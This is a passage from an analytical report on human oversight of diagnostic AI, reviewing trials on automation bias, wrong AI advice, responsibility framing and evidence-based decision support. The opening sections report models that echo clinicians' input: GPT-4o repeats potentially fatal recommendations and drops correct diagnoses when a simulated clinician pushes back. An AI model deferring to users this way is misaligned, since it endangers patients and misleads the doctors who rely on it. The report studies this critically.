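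How much an AI echoes its user depends heavily on the model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's notes. When the notes omitted the correct diagnosis, the share of lists that included it fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

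The clinician's notes also contained recommendations that could harm the patient. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o on data from the Everett trial and found that 8% of its lists matched at least three of the physician's diagnoses when it had not seen the physician's answer, compared with 79% when it had.

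In a further test, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5, with its reasoning mode on, did so in only 6 to 7% of cases, but when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer only about a quarter of the time. A doctor who uses such a model as a critic may get independent criticism but little useful discussion.

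Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians who use easily swayed models to get the AI's list of diagnoses before entering their own reasoning. Doctors can follow this workflow, which the paper calls "model-first", without reading the AI's answer first. Software could run the AI on the case alone and hide the result until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. The two opinions would then be independent, as the theory behind human-first designs assumes.

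### Keeping or changing a committed answer

In the French-led *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex cases. Doctors in the AI group gave their diagnoses, saw a suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise. The suggestion was fixed, so their first answers could not influence it. The other group worked without AI, so the trial tests the effect of AI advice given after a doctor's first diagnosis but does not compare it with advice given before.

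Doctors in the AI group included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. Wrong advice seemed to do little harm, since only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

That figure probably understates the risk. The AI group was right 25.4% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestions. If 69 answers are that 25.4%, the group gave about 272 answers in total, close to half of the trial's 556. The 69 therefore appear to be all of the group's initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right. If so, doctors received wrong advice on fewer than 69 of them, and the share they changed for the worse was higher than 1 in 69. That share may still be low, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

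Under-reliance was a much larger problem. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1% of cases, almost 20 percentage points more than the doctors it advised. Committing to an answer first may have made doctors reluctant to change it, but the trial had no AI-first group to test this. Bentegeac and colleagues attribute the gap to doctors filtering the AI's output through their existing reasoning.

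The AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who never received AI advice. The AI group had somewhat less experience, which may explain part of the difference. But doctors who know that help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer. If so, requiring a first answer would ensure less independent thought than its designers intend, and the lower effort would exaggerate any before-and-after improvement. The fair estimate of the AI's benefit here is therefore the 20-point difference between the groups, not the 32-point rise within the AI group.

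### Advice while the consultation is still going on

Some products give doctors no chance to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one such assistant with 13 Spanish family physicians, who each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In a random selection of these consultations, the assistant listened to the conversation and continually updated a list of possible diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

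Physicians listed a correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison group had no reference materials, so this difference overstates what the assistant would add to ordinary practice. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer.

The study controlled well for wrong advice by also running the assistant during the unassisted consultations, where physicians could not see it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, the two still matched in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the 29 matches therefore probably reflect cases that mislead both doctors and AI, rather than over-reliance. The remaining difference, about 17 percentage points after adjustment, could be due to over-reliance or chance. Other researchers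 have tested over-reliance more directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

The 29 of 51 and the kidney trial's 1 of 69 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that committing first protects doctors. The kidney trial counted doctors who abandoned a correct answer, while Cusacovich and colleagues counted every match with a wrong suggestion, including those where the physician would have been wrong anyway.

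Their results also varied with the difficulty of the case. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. They defined difficulty by how well the unassisted physicians had done, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern. If it holds up, it supports showing advice only on difficult cases, or only when the doctor asks for it.

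### An AI as the first reader of mammograms

In many breast-screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the first reader with an AI. Five radiologists and a commercial AI program marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 women's mammograms with either the AI's or a radiologist's marks on the screen. They could accept, dismiss or add marks, and made the final decision.

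In both arms, the deciding radiologist therefore saw someone else's answer before forming her own. The experiment varied where that answer came from and whether she was told its source. It did not directly test whether she should have looked at the mammogram unaided first.

| First reader | First reader's accuracy alone | Accuracy of the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% |

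(The abstract presents 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy, but the results section makes clear that it belongs to the final decision.)

The AI's false alarms account for most of the gap. Sossavi and colleagues set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the average radiologist. At that setting, it cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The second readers removed many of these false alarms, but not enough to close the gap. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, at the cancer rate typical of screening, 208 of every 1,000 women would be called back for further tests with the AI reading first, compared with 168 with a radiologist reading first.

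The second readers were nevertheless more critical of the AI than of their colleagues. Once the analysis accounted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI, mainly because second readers overturned its false alarms more readily. They also corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. Simple automation bias would have produced the opposite result. The readers may have been skeptical because they had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, a cheap measure that any hospital could copy.

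Their skepticism led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but they dismissed none that a radiologist had marked. In seven of the 13 cases they knew the AI had made the mark, and in six they did not, so prejudice against AI can't be the whole explanation. The AI's many false alarms may have made its correct marks easier to discount.

Omissions were harder to correct than false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed (38%). The numbers are small, but the difference fits the theory. Both rates could be lower in real screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and readers have less reason to be alert.

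A hospital that replaces the first reader with an AI should choose the AI's threshold by testing the AI and the second reader together. Even at a threshold where the AI finds as many cancers as radiologists do, it can produce more false alarms than the second reader will dismiss.

### A physician reviews the AI's consultation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of a design that gives the AI far more of the work. A version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE interviews the patient by text, and a second program checks each message to keep it from giving individual medical advice. The AI then writes a standard clinical note, which covers what the patient reported, any measurements, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis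 and what to do next. A primary care physician later reviews this work on a purpose-built screen called the "clinician cockpit", where she can read the full conversation and edit any part of the note. She then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the AI, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant separately took the patient's history. The human interviewers followed the same rule against giving advice as the AI and wrote the same documents. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

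| Who took the history and drafted | Leading diagnosis correct | Overall quality rated favorably | Draft message accepted, with or without edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 81.7% | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 35.0% | 80.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The AI's cases were rated much higher than the clinicians', although an automated grader built on Google's own Gemini model scored the diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues caution against treating the comparison as a measure of clinicians' ability, because physicians are not used to interviewing patients by text while withholding their opinion and had not been trained for it.

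Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing one of the AI's cases than physicians in an earlier Google study had spent conducting a full text consultation. This saving depends on a comparison between two studies. In the newer study, reviewers spent slightly longer on the AI's cases than on the human interviewers', probably because the AI's notes were longer. In later interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

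Reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and worsened them in about 22%. Their edits to the human interviewers' drafts improved the diagnoses in 17 to 20% of scenarios. In theory, reviewers help less when the draft is better.

Reviewers protect more than diagnostic quality. The AI's notes sometimes contained invented or misremembered facts, at about the same rate as the human interviewers' notes. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected these errors. Reviewers also often added urgent referrals or missing tests. But the independent raters judged that in 43.3% of cases the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately.

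Google has since tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories in a primary care clinic while a person supervised in real time. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and the AI's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians. These results are encouraging about the AI but show little about the supervision, because the supervisors never faced an emergency that would have tested them.

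Vedadi and colleagues call their approach "physician-centered", and in some respects it is. A physician is responsible for the decision, and ten practicing physicians helped design the screen. They asked for the familiar note format, access to the conversation and the ability to edit everything, and Google provided all three. Access to the conversation is especially valuable because a reviewer can check the AI's summary against what the patient wrote.

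Google had settled the physician's role before consulting anyone. In the instructions for the design exercise, the AI would question the patient, work out a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and contact the physician "for final approval". Participants could decide what the approval screen looked like but not whether approval was the right job for them. The reviewers in the main study later asked to be able to call patients, order tests or arrange emergency care, none of which the screen allowed. In this report's terms, the framing is machine-centered, though the interface is well designed. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge among the study's limitations that it is "fundamentally an AI-centric workflow".

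The reviewer reads the AI's diagnosis before forming her own, and she depends on the questions the AI asked. The AI covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, more than either human group. But if it never asked about a symptom, the transcript may not show that the patient has it.

A human-centered version could use most of the same software. The AI would still take the history, but the physician would first see only the conversation and the factual half of the note. She could have the AI ask further questions, write her own assessment, and only then compare it with the AI's. This would use up some of the time saved and, with an AI this accurate, might not improve the final diagnosis, but it would show how often the physician catches something the AI missed. The study had no such arm, so it does not show whether its reviewers would have judged better if they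 had made their own assessments first.

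## Clinical experiments with wrong AI advice and stated responsibility

To measure the share of an AI's errors that an overseer corrects (*c* in the formula for final accuracy), researchers need cases where they know the AI is wrong, and an accurate AI produces few of them. A program that reads 95% of X-rays correctly makes about five mistakes in 100, too few to distinguish a careful reader from a careless one.

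Waiting for natural errors has another drawback: cases that mislead the AI often mislead doctors too, as in the Spanish consultation study. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases each, first alone and then with ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1. When the AI's list omitted the right disease, the physicians' answers often failed to improve or got worse. The analysis counted these two outcomes together, so we can't tell how often the AI misled physicians and how often it simply didn't help.

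Many researchers therefore plant errors in the AI advice. Some choose the outputs by hand and tell participants that an AI program produced them. Others insert mistakes into a language model's real answers. Both methods let researchers control how often the advice is wrong and in which direction, and compare it with correct advice or no advice on the same cases. However, participants see far more errors than they would in ordinary work.

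### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and chest X-rays

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A fictitious AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

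| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives *c*, which more than doubles with experience, but even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was.

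These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done unaided, and they may have given some of the wrong ratings anyway. The AI's 30% error rate also makes the overall damage look larger than it would be in practice. If the very experienced radiologists behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would rate about 80% of mammograms correctly, compared with 71% in the experiment. But *c* could be lower in a real clinic, where radiologists see fewer AI errors.

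Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did measure how radiologists performed without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session, but in the other three they saw "normal" or "abnormal" on each X-ray, supposedly from an AI, and heard the experimenter read it aloud. The researchers had actually chosen these labels, marking four of the cancers normal and eight of the healthy patients abnormal.

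Only the instructions and the display changed between the AI sessions. In one, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept, and in another that they would be deleted. In the last session, the experimenter again said the results would be kept, and a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labeled abnormal. The table covers only the cases with wrong AI results.

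| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first row shows that the radiologists would have sent about half of these healthy patients for a scan without the AI, so the AI did not cause all the unnecessary scans. The missed cancers are more worrying, because the radiologists found nearly all the cancers unaided but missed between a fifth and a third of them when the AI called them normal. When the AI was right, it made the radiologists more accurate.

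The radiologists also followed wrong "abnormal" results slightly more often when they believed those results would stay on file. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when others could later see any disagreement. A hospital would want record-keeping to have the opposite effect. But the evidence is weak. The analysis covers only five radiologists because it excludes one who had suspected that the study was about the readers' behavior. Each of the five read eight cases with a wrong "abnormal" result, so the difference is about two readings out of 40. The corresponding difference in missed cancers could be due to chance, and nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit.

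The box seemed to help with missed cancers even though those X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes may have saved effort on the marked X-rays and left more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain the improvement.

Other studies also find that people search less well where a program has marked nothing. Bernstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with older mammogram software. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it found the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. Both results suggest that the radiologist in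 the machine-centered hospital would be less likely to find the nodule behind the heart than if she had never seen the draft.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

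Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received altered ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages appear to include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the harm occurred only in the altered cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on each of them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

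*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial plan published in advance, set a target of 25 physicians per group, close to the actual 22. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but not how much worse it is than no advice. It also had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped physicians resist wrong advice even though it did not make them immune to it.

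Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Compared with no explanation, the misleading ones lowered accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly improve it. EndoAI (2026) adds that the misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion. It also reports that students without explanations answered only 21% of the 25 questions correctly, which is about as well as guessing would do on questions with five options. The trial is a poor guide to qualified doctors because these students had little knowledge to check an explanation against.

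Relevant expertise seems to protect people from wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which an AI's fluent explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, deliberately wrong AI diagnoses made residents and general ophthalmologists less accurate but had no such effect on cornea specialists.

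In the Pakistani trial, a medical degree was not enough to keep doctors from following wrong AI advice, and long experience only partly protected Dratsch's radiologists. A plausible explanation is that doctors resist wrong advice when they know that kind of case well enough to have a firm answer of their own. If so, specialists would give a hospital its best oversight, although generalists and trainees may gain the most from AI when it is right.

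*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, labeling a draft as AI-generated will not by itself make its reviewer much more careful. The breast-screening readers described earlier were more critical of the AI, but they had been briefed on its typical mistakes.

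Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to approving a draft report. Primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. These figures do not include the mistakes physicians make when they write replies from scratch.

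### Four ways of assigning responsibility

In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch suggested that making sure users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested a version of this idea on licensed hospital doctors in China.

The experiment ran online between December 2025 and January 2026. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 doctors to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult.

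Every group used a human-first design, in which the doctor entered a diagnosis for each case and rated her confidence from 1 to 7 before seeing a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. She then recorded whether the two diagnoses matched. If they did, she went on to the next case, and if not, the software asked whether she wanted to revise hers.

The groups received different instructions about responsibility, and a control group received none. Doctors in the "full responsibility" group read that they alone were accountable, while those in the "equal responsibility" group read that they shared accountability with the AI's developers. Doctors in the "dynamic responsibility" group also acknowledged a responsibility statement at the start, and if their diagnosis differed from the AI's, the software reminded them of their accountability before they submitted a final answer. The article's text describes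 these reminders but does not quote them.

| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in points (95% interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

Doctors in the dynamic group got about one and a quarter more cases right out of ten than those in the control group, and they also did significantly better than the full-responsibility group. The equal-responsibility group did worse than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance. All four groups gave their own diagnosis first, yet the best and worst groups were 22 points apart, which shows that performance still depends heavily on other factors when the human goes first.

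The last column measures the gap between doctors' confidence and their accuracy, with zero as the ideal. It probably compares each doctor's average confidence with her average accuracy, although Liu and Wu's definition suggests a comparison for each answer. With a comparison for each answer, the dynamic group's gap of 0.040 would mean that its doctors had almost no confidence in their wrong answers, which made up 28% of the total. A comparison of averages would show that the dynamic group was not overconfident overall, but not that its doctors knew which of their answers were wrong.

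### What the responsibility experiment leaves open

The article doesn't report how often GPT-5.2 was right or mention planting any errors, so it shows how accurate the doctors' final diagnoses were but not how many AI errors they caught. The groups' initial diagnoses did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the differences probably arose after the doctors saw the AI's advice. Doctors in the dynamic and equal groups agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than the other doctors did.

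If GPT-5.2 was nearly always right, as one might expect on licensing-exam cases, more revision should have raised accuracy in both of these groups, but the equal group had the lowest accuracy. If GPT-5.2 was often wrong, the dynamic group must have been much better at choosing which advice to take. That would be an improvement in oversight (a higher *d′* in signal detection theory), but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

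The effect may also have little to do with responsibility. A reminder at the moment of disagreement makes the doctor pause, and a neutral message such as "please check this case again" might work equally well, but no group received one. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt. They suggest that sharing responsibility dilutes it, which would explain the equal group's results, but they acknowledge that this explanation is only plausible.

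The effects of timing and wording are also hard to separate. The methods section describes a group-specific prompt during each case, but the discussion contrasts the dynamic reminders with static statements made before the task.

With 24 doctors per group and ten cases each, the estimates are imprecise, and a few unusual cases could have influenced them. The analyst did not know which group was which, but the doctors knew what they had read about responsibility, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The equal group sizes are also a little odd, because simple randomization followed by nine exclusions would leave exactly 24 doctors in every group only about once in 900 tries. The platform may have filled quotas that the article does not mention.

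Liu and Wu preregistered their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterward. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but still advised readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully. A larger trial should repeat the experiment before any hospital relies on the results.

### Is it enough to name a responsible person?

Full responsibility is the arrangement closest to ordinary practice, where a doctor signs and answers for the result. Telling doctors they were fully responsible made almost no difference to accuracy, though the interval is wide enough to allow a gain or loss of about nine points. Doctors in the control group may have assumed they were fully responsible anyway. If so, the experiment shows that repeating the rule adds little, but not that doctors would be just as careful without it. The equal group's results suggest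 they might be less careful.

Responsibility could even weaken oversight. The radiologists in Bernstein's study seemed slightly more willing to follow a wrong AI result when disagreeing with it would be recorded, which resembles Woods's double bind. If a hospital records every time doctors disagree with the AI but never asks them to justify agreeing, it may encourage them to agree.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that human review of AI output depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Making someone responsible does not give them the knowledge or evidence they need to spot an error. In the Pakistani trial, physicians with training, time and ordinary reference materials still did worse when the AI advice was wrong.

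The dynamic reminder is more promising because it directs the doctor's attention to a particular case while she can still change her answer. It depends on a human-first design, since the software can detect a disagreement only if the doctor has already recorded a diagnosis.

Even in a human-first design, the reminder never appears when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. If they disagree often, doctors may start to click past it, and Liu and Wu warn of this alert fatigue. A better test would use AI advice with known errors at a realistic rate and compare the responsibility reminder with a neutral request to look again. It would need many more cases per doctor to show whether the reminder still works after a hundred disagreements.

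## Experiments that replace the recommendation with evidence or criticism

In nearly all the clinical experiments so far, the AI gave the doctor an answer. Researchers have tested three other kinds of support much less than recommendations. Hypothesis-driven support gives evidence about options the person chooses, process-oriented support helps with the work that leads up to a decision, and critiquing comments on the person's own answer.

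### Evidence about the options a person is considering

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always says which option is best and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you propose to do and gives evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never recommends an option. Miller argues that most AI decision aids work like Bluster. Someone who disagrees with such an aid gets little help from its explanation, which only supports the aid's own choice.

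Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI" and models it on how people explain something surprising. A doctor notices a symptom, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each one, and provisionally accepts the one that fits best. The AI can help her narrow the list, and it supplies evidence about whichever cause she selects. If the AI recommended a diagnosis instead, she would also have to work out why it chose that answer and whether to believe it.

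Miller expects this approach to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because people have no recommendation to follow or reject. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. That excludes much of AI oversight, such as a radiologist's review of hundreds of routine X-rays.

A program can express evidence as a number, the *weight of evidence*:

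weight of evidence = log *P*(*E* | *H*) − log *P*(*E* | not *H*)

*P*(*E* | *H*) is the probability of seeing the evidence *E* if the hypothesis *H* is true, and *P*(*E* | not *H*) is its probability if *H* is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it.

In an invented example, 20% of a clinic's patients with a cough have pneumonia. Fever occurs in 60% of the patients with pneumonia and 15% of the others. Fever is therefore four times as common with pneumonia, which gives it a weight of +2, the base-2 logarithm of 4. A normal white blood cell count occurs in 30% of the patients with pneumonia and 60% of the others, so it is half as common with pneumonia and has a weight of −1. A patient with both findings has a total weight of +1, which doubles the odds of pneumonia from 1:4 to 1:2 and raises the probability from 20% to 33%.

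The evidence favors pneumonia, yet the patient probably doesn't have it. A screen that shows only the weights leaves out how common the disease is, which matters most when the disease is rare. Adding the weights is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, so a program that scored fever and chills separately would count much of the same evidence twice.

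### Pricing houses with and without a recommendation

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs using weights of evidence. The researchers asked 302 people online to classify 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, as low, medium or high in price from six facts, such as location and age. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, without the prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of the 12.

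| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for and against every option | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

Two of the groups never saw the prediction, so for them over-reliance means giving the same wrong answer as the model. Showing evidence for every option cut over-reliance by about 20 percentage points compared with showing a recommendation. Showing only the evidence for a hidden prediction cut it as much, but participants in that group disagreed with the model on 41% of the houses the model got right. Le and colleagues think these participants struggled to interpret the evidence because they could not see which price it supported.

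The Brier score combines accuracy with confidence by penalizing confident wrong answers. The hypothesis-driven group did significantly better than the others, but the gain was small. By the paper's definition, a participant who rated every answer 50% likely would have scored 0.25, better than every group's average.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction found the right price, which favors the hypothesis-driven group because it rejected more wrong predictions. With a model that is right half the time, as in this experiment, the formula for final accuracy gives 61% with evidence for every option and 54% with a recommendation. If people behaved the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time, evidence would give 73% and a recommendation 77%, and both groups would do better by always accepting the model's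 prediction. The two designs would be equally accurate with a model that is right about 76% of the time.

In a second experiment, 95 other participants explained their answers in writing. The hypothesis-driven group used the model's evidence more often than the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. Some in that group noticed that the evidence for two prices was almost equally strong, which a single recommendation would not have shown.

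Evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". The evidence comes from the same model as the recommendation, so hiding the recommendation does not remove the model's mistakes. Even when they saw evidence for every option, participants repeated more than half of the model's errors.

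### A retest with a language model

The gain did not reappear when Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea with a language model in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. GPT-4 had produced the advice in advance, and it was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, three saw recommendations with various kinds of support, and the hypothesis-driven group explored evidence without a recommendation.

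Neither overall accuracy nor *d′*, the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, differed significantly between the groups. This fits the house-price figures, which imply a difference of less than two points when the AI is right 70% of the time. However, the hypothesis-driven group's *d′* improved the most between training, when participants learned whether they were right, and the final test. If that holds up over longer periods, it would be a reason to expect evidence to preserve skill better, but most people finished this experiment in about 35 minutes.

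Participants who saw recommendations did have a lower threshold for saying that a theme was present than those without AI. The shift was smaller for participants who saw only the evidence, and could be due to chance. People who knew more about this type of task were better at it, but their thresholds shifted just as much. All the participants were laypeople, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

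Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and compare it to a forensic analyst becoming quicker to accuse a suspect. But participants without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved them toward a neutral threshold. A greater readiness to say yes would be harmful for the analyst but possibly helpful for a radiologist who is missing cancers. The article also reports no direct comparison of thresholds between evidence alone and recommendations, and the gap between evidence alone and a plain recommendation was small relative to the uncertainty.

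### Showing clinicians where to look

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing an AI for clinicians that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to want an explanation of how the model worked, but the clinicians could not say what they needed, so the developers watched them at work. When three clinicians disagreed about an infant, one replayed the ten seconds that worried her until the other two saw the problem too. The developers then graphed the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video so that clinicians could replay the parts the model had rated as risky.

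The team tested the system on nine infants and showed clinicians its output only after they had decided on treatment. In one case, the clinicians had seen no signs of cerebral palsy and the model gave a risk of 8%, with a rise near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of the condition but is usually a coincidence when it appears alone.

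In another case, the clinicians thought the risk was low, but the model put it at 76%. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" the specialist said. She watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

Clinicians can usually diagnose the condition with confidence only when a child is one to two years old, so nobody could tell at the time of the study which judgment was right. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants, and it shows how a disagreement can lead doctors to look again, but not whether they become more accurate. The system also gave an overall risk, so it was not purely hypothesis-driven. Its advantage over a bare score was that clinicians could look at the model's evidence and check it themselves.

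### Reasons from a language model

A language model can also give its reasons in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of those reasons matters. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans.

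| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
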